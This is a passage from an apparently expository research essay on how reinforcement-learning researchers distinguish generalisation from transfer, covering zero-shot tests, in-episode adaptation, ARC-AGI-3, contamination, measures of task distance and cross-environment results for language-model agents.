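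Rusu and colleagues trained agents on the basic version of each game and then tested them on the other versions without further training. The agents sometimes did well, but their scores varied greatly between versions. Much of the variation came from combinations of changes and could not be predicted by adding up the effect of each change alone. The researchers then trained the agents for 10 million steps on each new version, a twentieth of the usual amount. The earlier training helped in most cases, though the agents had limited success with versions that combined several changes.

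Rusu and colleagues report results before and after practice separately, so readers can tell whether an agent had practised even if the terms are merged. The description of the experiment provides everything the other criteria would reveal.

### Where the verdicts conflict

The table applies each criterion to the three cases.

| Criterion for transfer | New layout, no practice | Real robot, no practice | New job, an hour's practice |
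|---|---|---|---|
| The agent practises on the target | Generalisation | Generalisation | Transfer |
| The target lies outside the source distribution | Generalisation | Transfer | Transfer |
| The engineers know the boundary | Transfer | Transfer | Transfer |
| The agent is told of the boundary | Generalisation | Generalisation | Transfer |
| No line | Both | Both | Both |

The new job counts as transfer on every row, and the rows differ only on whether it is also generalisation. The real robot causes the most trouble in practice, because two widely used accounts classify it differently. Kirk and colleagues base their classification on the robot doing no further training after it arrives, while François-Lavet and colleagues base theirs on the robot being in an environment the simulator didn't produce. Both facts can be true of one robot, so more evidence about the robot wouldn't settle the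 disagreement.

This also explains why "zero-shot transfer" sounds natural to some researchers and contradictory to others. If transfer requires practice on the target, the phrase is a contradiction, because "zero-shot" means without that practice. If transfer only requires a target outside the source distribution, the phrase describes the physical robot exactly. It also makes sense if transfer only requires that the engineers know about the boundary. If no line separates transfer from generalisation, zero-shot transfer is another name for zero-shot generalisation.

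Kirk and colleagues use the term "zero-shot policy transfer", where "transfer" means moving the policy from the training environments to the test environments. It does not refer to the field of transfer learning or to any benefit from earlier learning.

### Two agents on one task

A more dependable difference is in what researchers measure. For transfer, they compare two agents on the same target task, one with the earlier training and one without it. For generalisation, they usually measure a single agent's average return on unseen instances. The generalisation gap is also a comparison, but between one agent's returns on two sets of instances.

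An agent can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other. Suppose the robot that learned to stack parcels in an hour now earns a good average return of 0.5. If a robot with no experience of fetching also reaches 0.5 in an hour, the earlier training contributed nothing by that point. A robot that earns only 0.05 in a very difficult warehouse has a poor score for generalisation, but if a beginner would earn −1.1 there, it still has a jumpstart of 1.15.

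The new job is therefore an incomplete example of transfer. An hour is short only compared with the time the robot would have needed without its earlier training, and someone has to train a second robot from scratch to find that out. For a fair comparison, both robots need the same learning algorithm, the same amount of practice and equally careful choice of settings.

Jumpstart can be either kind of measurement, depending on how it is defined. Taylor and Stone define it as an improvement over the agent's initial, random policy. Rusu and colleagues use "jumpstart" and "zero-shot transfer" for the plain score an agent gets on the target before it has any data from that target. By their definition, the pretrained robot's jumpstart is 0.1 instead of 1.2, and the measurement is the same as for zero-shot generalisation.

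Subtracting the random policy's score often makes little difference, because a random policy usually does badly. It can matter when the trained agent does badly too. In Keshari's tests, the agents that scored below random play on new levels of Heist had a jumpstart of −0.27 as Taylor and Stone measure it.

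## Whether learning during the test counts as generalisation

The most common way to distinguish generalisation from transfer learning is by whether the agent trains further on the test environment. This test is hard to apply to an agent with memory, which can behave differently at the end of an episode than at the start even though its weights stay fixed.

### Policies with memory

Suppose the parcel robot arrives in a warehouse with a smoother floor. Its route has six corners, and each skid adds five seconds. A robot that acts only on its current camera image skids at every corner and loses 30 seconds, while one that remembers its first skid brakes earlier at the other five and loses only five seconds. The trip takes 40 seconds without skids, so their returns are 0.3 and 0.55.

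Kirk and colleagues would accept 0.55 as a zero-shot result. They forbid further training, but they let the policy take the whole history of the episode as its input:

π(aₜ | s₁, a₁, r₁, …, sₜ)

Written this way, the robot's rule is "brake early if an earlier corner ended in a skid" both before and after the skid. The skid changes only the rule's input.

The five lost seconds count towards the return, so the robot's score reflects the time it loses while learning. If its memory is cleared when the episode ends, it will skid at the first corner again next time, and an average over many episodes describes a single policy. If the engineers updated the weights after each episode, the average would mix the returns of different policies.

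Still, anyone watching the robot would say it had learned something about the floor. The definition also sets no limit on episode length, so a week of practice counts as zero-shot if the episode lasts a week. Kirk and colleagues leave many meta-learning methods out of their survey, but they recommend future work on fast adaptation during the test.

### Why a visible task becomes partly hidden

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that the best zero-shot policy often needs to learn within an episode, which is a stronger reason to allow such learning. Their main example is a guessing game. At the start of each episode, the agent sees an image from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes with ten possible labels. A correct guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent must guess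 again for the same image. The game is fully observable because the image determines the label, so an agent that knew every image's label would guess correctly the first time.

A deep Q-network trained on this game learned to give one fixed answer for each image. On a new image, it was either right immediately or repeated the same wrong answer at every step. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that tried the labels in order of confidence. All three did equally well on the training images, but the plain network did worse than both variants on new ones.

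An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a new image shows a shoe. Given everything the agent saw in training, the shoe is an ankle boot with probability 0.5, a sneaker with probability 0.3 and a sandal with probability 0.2. The agent guesses "ankle boot" first, and the episode stops after 20 guesses.

| What the agent does after a wrong first guess | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Repeats "ankle boot" | 0.5 × (−20) = −10 |
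| Guesses at random among the ten labels | about −4.4 |
| Tries "sneaker", then "sandal" | 0.3 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.7 |

Ghosh and colleagues begin their general argument by noting that the agent's training images are consistent with many possible environments. In one, the new image is an ankle boot, and in another it is a sneaker. In any one of these environments, the best policy is to give a single answer. But the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and it can't tell from the image because it hasn't learned to classify such images reliably. The label is therefore hidden from this agent, though a better-trained agent could see it.

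They call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. "Epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge, and a POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, one in which the agent can't see the whole state. Let D be the evidence from training, and P(M | D) the probability that the true environment is M, given that evidence. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP begins by drawing an environment M from P(M | D). The agent then acts in M until the episode ends, and sees the states of M but never learns which environment it got. The return of a policy π in this problem is

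J_epistemic(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

The right-hand side is the expected return of π at test time, given the evidence. The policy that does best in the epistemic POMDP is therefore the one that generalises best. In a partially observed problem, an action can also provide information, as when a wrong guess rules out a label. A policy that uses this information will usually get a higher return than one that ignores it.

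Adding memory to the deep Q-network would not have been enough. After sufficient training it classifies every training image correctly, so it gets no practice in responding to mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues make the same point with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map of the training zoos perfectly, so training teaches it to use the map. If it then misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would have done better to look through the windows.

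With enough training zoos, the robot's map reading would pass 95% and the problem would disappear, so the argument matters most when training instances are few. The equation also holds only if the probabilities assigned before training were right, and finding the exact best policy is intractable in all but the simplest problems. Ghosh and colleagues' approximate method, which trains an ensemble of policies, nevertheless improved test scores on several Procgen games. Their argument may also help to explain why Keshari's agents did far better in Miner when they sampled their actions than when they always took the most probable one, since an agent that samples is less likely to repeat the same mistake forever.

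### Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large early demonstration of meta-learning, which means training an agent to learn new tasks quickly. The agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world, an extended version of XLand with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The extension added rules that turn some objects into others. For example, a rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube whenever they come close together. The designers could hide all or part of a rule, so the agent had to experiment to discover it.

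A trial was one attempt at a task and lasted 10 to 40 seconds. In training, an episode consisted of one to six trials of the same task. The world reset after each trial, but the agent kept its memory until the end of the episode, so it could use what it discovered in the first trial to earn reward in the second. Training thus built a learning procedure into the agent's memory, and this procedure worked at test time without any change to the weights.

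The agent saw the world through a first-person camera. Its memory was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which can use a long sequence of earlier observations. A plain recurrent network, an older type of memory, failed to adapt in these tasks. Most randomly chosen tasks would have been too easy or too hard for the agent to learn from, so an automatic curriculum selected those at the edge of its ability.

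The researchers tested the agent on unseen tasks with between 1 and 13 trials. The maximum was more than twice as many as it ever had in training. Its scores improved with extra trials on over 80% of the test tasks, and it adapted on a similar timescale to trained human players.

Whether these results are zero-shot depends on what counts as an episode. If all 13 trials form one episode, the agent has fixed weights and a memory that lasts for one episode, like the robot that remembers its first skid. If each trial is an episode, the agent has had twelve practice episodes before the last one. DeepMind described the agent as adapting "few-shot". The terms are not settled either, since an earlier meta-learning paper that DeepMind built on swaps the meanings of "trial" and "episode".

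Each trial also started from the same state, apart from the direction the agent faced, so an agent that had found a solution could largely repeat it. The task was new only in the first trial, and the late scores measure how well the agent had learned that particular task rather than how well it handled an unfamiliar one.

### ARC-AGI-3

Language models now adapt in a similar way, using their saved text and reasoning as memory. The best-known test of this is ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the puzzle benchmark that Chollet introduced in 2019. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the benchmark's 135 small turn-based games, 110 of which are private. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell.

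Nobody tells the agent the rules or what counts as winning. It has to explore, build a model of how the game works, infer the goal, then plan how to reach it and carry out the plan. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas the player should have learned in the earlier ones. The games avoid words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go".

The score counts the actions an agent needs when it meets a game for the first time, so exploring costs as much as carrying out a plan. Ten members of the public tried each game. For every level, the benchmark ranks those who finished it by their number of actions and takes the middle person's count, h, as the human baseline. If the agent needs a actions, its score for the level is

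S = min(1.15, h / a)²

An agent that takes 40 actions on a level where the human baseline is 20 scores (20/40)² = 0.25. An unfinished level scores 0. (The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, but the formula squares 1.15, which gives about 132%.) The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent finished.

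These weights favour agents that start slowly and improve, because extra actions on the early levels lower the score only slightly. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. An agent that needs twice the human number of actions on the first two levels, and exactly the human number on the other three, scores (0.25 × 3 + 12) / 15 = 0.85. An agent that matches people on the first two levels but needs twice as many actions on the rest scores (3 + 0.25 × 12) / 15 = 0.40. The Foundation chose these weights because the first level is a deliberately easy introduction, which an agent can sometimes finish by luck.

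When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved it. The table shows three models' scores in two set-ups, with figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard set-up (%) | Provider's memory features (%) |
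|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

Faisal reports that the highest score in the standard set-up is 81.2%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's results page, which doesn't separate the set-ups, lists that model at 97.72% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%.

In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for such features in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official test. The Decoder explains that the official software at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that it used one standard set-up for all companies to keep the comparison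 fair, and it now reports results from both.

GPT-6 Astra can gain more than 35 points with no further training. A claim about how well it handles new games therefore has to specify the memory as well as the model, because saying only that there was "no further training" leaves out something that greatly affects the result.

The high scores also came without long practice. With the provider's memory features and the most reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood a game's mechanics, it generally played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even once they could finish the games. However, the games are deterministic, have fixed goals and don't advance while the model reasons. That reasoning doesn't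 count as an action, but a robot sliding towards a shelf has no time for it.

### Adaptation and first contact

People who count adaptation as generalisation can argue that finding things out is a large part of handling a new situation. A player can't know from training the goal of a game that someone has just invented. DeepMind's researchers make a similar argument in support of Adaptive Agent. They say that for any agent with limited reasoning power, there are tasks it can't solve by applying its existing policy but can solve if it learns quickly from feedback. Excluding such learning would limit generalisation to situations where earlier experience contains the answer. On Ghosh and colleagues' account, it would even exclude the best available behaviour in a guessing game with only ten labels.

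The argument on the other side is that an agent's later success can hide what it did when it first arrived. Two parcel robots with fixed weights might make five deliveries each in a new warehouse and keep their memories from one trip to the next:

| Trial | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 |

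Robot B hits a shelf on its first trip, then becomes much better than robot A. Reporting only their average scores would make the robots look identical, and reporting only the last trial would leave out the collision. An owner who stores glassware should choose robot A, but one who stores cushions and expects the robot to work for years should probably choose robot B.

Both arguments are sound, because they concern different questions about the same agent. The first identifies an ability that a definition of generalisation should include. The second is a reason to separate the scores, which we can do while still accepting that robot B generalises. It matters most where a single early mistake can have serious consequences, and hardly at all in a game that the player can restart without penalty.

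Reporting the score for every trial would separate the agent's performance on the first trial from its later improvement. Unlike the measures of learning speed used in transfer research, this doesn't require training a second agent from scratch. Researchers would also have to report what the agent kept between trials and whether its weights changed, so that readers could tell whether robot B remembered the shelf or was retrained between trials.

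The number of trials matters even for the first score. Adaptive Agent receives information about the trial it is in, so it could reasonably spend an early trial experimenting if it expects several more. Ghosh and colleagues' agent has only one test episode, so thorough exploration isn't worthwhile. To learn how an agent behaves when it has a single chance, researchers should give it a single trial rather than take the first result from a series of 13. ARC-AGI-3 publishes a method for scoring each level separately, but its levels get harder, so a score that falls from one level to the next doesn't mean the agent has stopped learning.

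### Learning that never stops

Continual learning removes the boundary between training and testing. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. One of its examples is an environment that keeps switching between several Markov decision processes, where an agent that settled on one policy would be out of date after the next switch. Because training never ends in this setting, we can't measure how the agent performs after it.

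Abel and colleagues define "never stop learning" relative to a set of basic behaviours, which the analyst chooses. An agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it acts exactly like one member of the set. Otherwise it is still searching among them. Suppose the parcel robot keeps its memory permanently and adjusts its braking whenever the floor changes. If the set contains only rules that map the current camera image to an action, the robot never settles on one of them, so it never stops learning. If the set also contains policies with memory, the robot's way of adjusting is itself a member of the set, so the robot has been following a fixed policy all along.

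The disagreement over zero-shot tests comes from the same choice. Kirk and colleagues treat a policy with memory as one fixed behaviour, while someone who watches the robot's braking change sees it move from one behaviour to another. Both descriptions fit the facts about the robot, so "learning" is a poor basis for a test unless the tester also says which changes in behaviour count as learning.

Trial numbers are less useful when learning is continuous, but engineers can often count from a change instead. If the owner rearranges the shelves every Monday, they can average the returns from the robot's first delivery after each rearrangement, then from its second, and so on. A floor that wears smooth over a year changes too gradually for this. In that case, the engineers could save a copy of the robot each month, stop the copy from updating its weights or carrying memories from one delivery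 to the next, and run it beside the original. The copy's returns would show how well the robot copes with the worn floor using what it already knew, and the difference between the copy's returns and the original's would show how much continued learning helps.

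## What counts as prior experience and how far a test deviates from it

The parcel robot's engineers know which warehouses are new to it because they keep a record of every warehouse it has worked in. Outsiders have no such record for most agents built on language models. These agents learn from a vast amount of text before their reinforcement learning begins, and the companies behind the leading models publish neither that text nor a full list of the environments used in later training. Outsiders can therefore measure how well an agent does on a test but can't tell how much of the test it had already seen.

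### Agents without a training record

Contamination occurs when a test's tasks, their solutions or close copies of them appear in the training data. For example, researchers still test agents on WebShop, a simulated shopping site published in 2022. Web text written since then could include descriptions of WebShop's tasks or transcripts of other agents solving them. If a model was trained on that text, a good score might reflect memorisation of WebShop rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar shops.

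Even people who train a model themselves may lack a record of most of its earlier training. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, gave an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) extra training on office work and tested it on five outside benchmarks. They report that the model did better after this training, which included none of the benchmarks' tasks or graders. They don't claim that the benchmarks were new to the model, because they can't audit the text it had learned from earlier.

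Comparing the model before and after training removes much of the problem, since both versions have read the same text. But this comparison shows whether the extra training helped with tasks that weren't part of it, not whether the finished agent can handle something it has never seen. The training might even have helped by making the model better at using what it had memorised about a benchmark.

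Holding back some tasks from the training environment doesn't solve this either. Mehta and colleagues point out that an agent can exploit the format a tool expects, the way a grader reads its answers or the template behind the tasks, all of which stay the same in the held-out tasks. They used their own 40 held-out tasks only to check that the training had worked.

A more direct remedy is to write tests that nobody can have trained on. ARC-AGI-3, for example, keeps most of its games private. Those games may still be familiar to a model, because its developer could have trained it on the public games and thousands of imitations. Outsiders wouldn't know how much the private games differed from that training data.

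Researchers also have to choose how much of an agent's past counts as prior experience. It can include only the last stage of training, all of the reinforcement learning, or the text the agent was trained on as well. For developer-aware generalisation, it also includes what the developers knew. Experiments on language-model agents usually count only the last stage, because that is the part the researchers control.

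### Four ways to measure deviation

Even with a complete training record, researchers need a way to measure how far a test deviates from it. The simplest measure is the size of the change in some parameter. If the parcel robot trained on floors with a friction coefficient of at least 0.6, a floor at 0.5 deviates less than one at 0.3. Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues suggest building benchmarks on this principle. A generator would produce tasks with a controlled degree of similarity, and researchers would increase the difference between tasks until an algorithm could no longer transfer efficiently.

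Parameters have no common unit, however, so nobody can say whether lowering the friction by 0.1 is a larger deviation than dimming the lights by half. Equal steps on a single scale can also have very different effects. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built 179 visual environments with preset difficulty levels. When the level rose from 0 to 2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 77% of its accuracy on the NQueens puzzle but only 13% on a puzzle about paths across a grid. These levels measure difficulty rather than deviation from experience, since a hard puzzle can still be familiar. Many real changes, such as moving the robot from a warehouse to a hospital, don't correspond to any parameter.

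Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner, in *Proposal*, an online post, suggest studying how much computation an agent needs to generalise as its problems become more complex. They would vary the size of the world, the range of goals, the available actions and the number of other players. In the simplest case, a policy picks one fixed action for every combination of state and game, so the number of possible policies is

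|A|^(|S| × |G|)

where |A|, |S| and |G| are the numbers of actions, states and games. With two actions, ten states and three games there are 2³⁰ policies, about a billion, and an eleventh state multiplies that by eight. The post warns that this probably exaggerates the difficulty, because real networks exploit similarities between states.

The formula measures how complex a set of problems is, but not how far a new problem lies from that set. Meulemans and colleagues write in the post that testing agents outside their training distribution requires a meaningful distance between tasks, and that finding one "could deserve a project on its own". Without one, they would accept a qualitative argument that a task is new and relevant, for example because it contains objects or games that were absent from training. A reader objects in a comment under the post that some settings matter more than others,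 and asks how anyone would define the diversity of problems.

We can also compare transition probabilities and rewards directly, as the simulation lemma does to bound how much returns can change. But the lemma uses the largest difference over all states and actions, so a single door that is open in one warehouse and locked in another can make the two maximally different, even if the robot never goes near it. The comparison also requires both environments to have the same states and actions, so it can't be applied to a shopping site and a house.

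This distance also doesn't reflect how a task looks to the agent. Meng and colleagues trained agents on a puzzle about finding the longest path, with and without a caption describing the image. The two versions had identical rules and rewards, so the distance between them would be zero. Yet the agent with captions soon came close to the best possible return, while the other made little progress.

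Researchers can also compare the meaning of task instructions. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on tasks that combine several online services, such as choosing a restaurant to suit a flight's arrival time and a hotel's location. It then divided the tasks in outside benchmarks into four groups by how similar their instructions were in meaning to the training instructions. Both model sizes it compared improved on average even in the least similar group of each benchmark, and greater similarity did not consistently bring larger gains.

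Tasks with similar wording can require very different work. "Fetch the parcel from shelf 4" and "fetch the parcel from shelf 40" differ by one digit, but the second task might require going through a cold store. Comparing interfaces can reveal some differences that aren't in the wording, such as whether the environment lists the valid actions or rejects any command that isn't phrased exactly right. Someone still has to decide which features to compare and how much weight to give each one.

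The remaining option is human judgement, which can cover any change but varies from person to person. It also becomes circular if people call two tasks similar because training on one helped with the other. Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues found that transfer works well only where the tasks are somewhat similar, and they write that in this sense "generalization is in the eye of the beholder".

They call for a universal measure of task similarity, while accepting that no existing measure covers every dimension. They suggest building a public database of tasks and transfer experiments, then training a network on it to combine existing similarity measures with past results and output a single probability that transfer will succeed. This could help an engineer choose a source task, but it would probably be least reliable for tasks unlike any in the database, which matter most here.

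### Easier tasks and other environments

These distinctions matter because success on small deviations does not reliably predict success on large ones. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured both. They trained the language model Qwen2.5 at two sizes, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B), in five text environments: WebShop, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (a simple grid world).

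For the small deviations, they divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones by how well the 7B model did on them before training. Training on the easy tasks alone raised the 7B model's score on hard WebShop tasks from 17.4 to 77.5, and the 3B model's score on hard ALFWorld tasks from 8.0 to 82.0. The gain was smallest on SearchQA, where the 7B model's score on hard questions rose from 10.4 to 21.1.

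For the large deviations, they trained each model in one environment and tested it in all five without further training. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over eight attempts.

| Model and training | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Gain where trained | Average gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 15.3 | 23.7 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 61.8 | | |
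| 3B, WebShop | 87.9 | 25.8 | 18.5 | 23.1 | 70.9 | +72.6 | +6.3 |
| 3B, SearchQA | 23.0 | 41.8 | 22.8 | 12.1 | 65.7 | +18.1 | +4.7 |
| 3B, TextCraft | 14.5 | 22.2 | 73.9 | 11.0 | 63.7 | +59.4 | −0.7 |
| 3B, ALFWorld | 21.9 | 23.5 | 24.9 | 91.8 | 64.7 | +78.6 | +4.9 |
| 3B, BabyAI | 28.4 | 22.6 | 16.8 | 4.5 | 86.6 | +24.7 | +1.4 |
| 7B, before training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | | |
| 7B, WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
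| 7B, SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| 7B, TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| 7B, BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The 3B model gained 78.6 points in ALFWorld after training there, but only 4.9 on average in the other four environments. Across all five kinds of training, the average gain in environments a model hadn't trained in was 3.3 points for the 3B model and 3.4 for the 7B model. Of the 40 scores in such environments, 28 rose and 12 fell.

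The easy-to-hard results predicted these gains poorly. For the 7B model, ALFWorld produced the largest easy-to-hard improvement (68.3 points) but the second-smallest average gain in other environments. SearchQA produced the smallest easy-to-hard improvement (10.7 points) but the second-largest average gain in other environments. The two rankings agree somewhat better for the 3B model, and five environments are too few to establish whether one result predicts the other.

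The worst result was the 7B model's score on WebShop, which fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues blame the list of available actions that BabyAI shows at every step. They think the agent came to depend on this list and got worse at long chains of reasoning, so it could no longer choose valid actions in other environments.

This may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it. The 3B model saw the same lists in BabyAI, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. Any distance between BabyAI and WebShop is the same for both models, so it can't explain why the 3B model improved and the 7B model got worse. In ALFWorld the effects were reversed, as the 3B model fell from 13.2 to 4.5 and the 7B model gained slightly.

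Unlike a distance, the gains also depended on direction. Training on SearchQA raised the two models' WebShop scores by 7.7 and 18.5 points, but training on WebShop raised their SearchQA scores by only about 2 points. Xi and colleagues attribute the larger gains to the search skills that both environments need. The untrained agent tended to paste its whole instruction into the shop's search box, whereas the agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details. Part of the asymmetry may come from the target environments. SearchQA and ALFWorld, which benefited least from training on other environments, both reject any action that isn't exactly valid, and ALFWorld's only response is "Nothing happens."

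The order of an agent's training environments can matter, so even a full list of them may not be enough to describe its prior experience. When the 7B model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA, it scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft and 10 points higher on ALFWorld than when it trained in the opposite order. The original version of the paper described transfer to unseen environments as "weaker" than generalisation within one environment. The conference version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls it "unstable", which suits these results better.

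### Realism and resemblance

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found losses where Xi and colleagues had mostly found small gains. Liu's team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target) and SciWorld (which has tasks like ALFWorld's, but set in a laboratory). The table shows success rates for the version of the model that could attempt all four, along with the average length of a state description and of an attempt in each training environment.

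| Training | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | Sokoban (%) | SciWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | trained here | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 17.0 | trained here | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 20.0 | 34.0 | trained here | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | trained here |

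All twelve scores outside the training environment fell. ALFWorld most resembles SciWorld, yet training on it lowered the SciWorld score the most, even more than training on Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither realism nor similar text was the main factor. Training on SciWorld or Sokoban preserved other skills best, and both environments had long state descriptions and long attempts (a failed attempt counted as 50 steps). ALFWorld's descriptions were short, and WebShop's tasks needed less planning.

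Four environments are too few to separate the effects of these two properties from those of other differences between the environments, and the paper calls this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". Training in ALFWorld also produced the largest gain in its own environment, so the model might have specialised more. To check this, the researchers trained in Sokoban for twice as long, until the gain there exceeded ALFWorld's, and this still did less harm elsewhere than training in ALFWorld.

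They tested the effect of longer descriptions more directly by adding irrelevant text to the states during training, such as a description of a monitor showing a shopping page in an ALFWorld room. For the version of the model in the table, this raised the combined score in the other environments by 7.0% after ALFWorld training, 33.4% after WebShop training and 5.7% after Sokoban training, but all three scores remained below the model's scores before reinforcement learning. Whether the agent reasoned step by step during training also mattered. After ALFWorld training with this reasoning, the model solved 30.5% of WebShop tasks, compared with 1.0% after the same training without it.

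Before reinforcement learning, this version of the model had a warm-up in which it learned from expert demonstrations in SciWorld and from its own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop, so of the "unseen" environments only Sokoban was new to it. Most of the losses in the table are therefore cases of forgetting rather than failures in a new environment. A version without the warm-up lost more in the environments the warm-up had covered. After WebShop training, its ALFWorld score fell by 58%, compared with 22% for the version with the warm-up. On Sokoban, however, the version without the warm-up gained 2%, while the other lost 36%.

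This may also help explain the disagreement with Xi and colleagues. Training in ALFWorld raised WebShop scores for both of their models but lowered them for both versions of the Llama model. Both Llama versions had already been trained in WebShop, so they had more WebShop skill to lose. The experiments also used different model families, so prior training may not be the whole explanation.

### Transfer between subjects and between puzzles

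The studies by Xi and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues compared a handful of environments. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 open-weight models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. They chose models whose developers had disclosed the reinforcement learning data, so at least that part of the models' training was known. They tested the models on 16 sets of questions in mathematics, programming and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

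Individual models varied widely around these averages. Six of the 18 models improved outside their training subjects, and eight got worse in the subjects they were trained on. One programming model with 7 billion parameters gained 30.1 points in its own subject and lost 23.3 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family gained about 25 points in its own subject and 24 elsewhere.

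Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of reasoning involved. Mathematics and programming have strict, step-by-step solutions, and models trained on one often improved at the other. Models trained only on programming gained more on mathematics (15.4 points) than on programming (9.5). Training on either gave little or no improvement in law, finance or medicine. Training on one "knowledge-intensive" subject didn't reliably improve performance on another either. One model's accuracy at checking facts against tables fell from 64.2% to 48.4% after training on financial questions. The label groups subjects that look alike to a person, but a model may need different skills for each.

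To rule out differences between developers, they also trained one small model separately on 40,000 problems from each of the three areas. None of the three versions improved significantly overall outside its own area, although mathematics training helped with programming. When they repeated the mathematics training with a different starting model, its average score outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, whereas the original model's had fallen by 1.8. In both cases, the gain in mathematics exceeded the change elsewhere by about five points, so this gap was more stable than the direction of the change elsewhere. Each answer was a complete episode, so these results may not carry over to agents that act over many steps.

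Gym-V makes a similar comparison with visual tasks. Meng and colleagues trained a model on one of six categories of puzzle and tested it on held-out environments from all six, including the one used for training. The table shows the change in score, in points.

| Trained on | Algorithmic | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
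| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

If the categories measured distance well, the largest number in each column would be on the diagonal, but this is true of only three of the six columns. For algorithmic, graph and logic tasks, training on another category helped more than training on the same one, though several of the differences are small enough that another training run might reverse them.

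The gains are asymmetric here too, with logic training adding 11.0 points on cognition tasks and cognition training adding 5.8 on logic tasks. Meng and colleagues take this as a sign that some skills are prerequisites for others. They attribute the losses to habits that help on one task and hurt on another. For example, the answer to a geometry task is often a single number that the model can estimate from the picture, whereas algorithmic tasks require it to simulate a process step by step.

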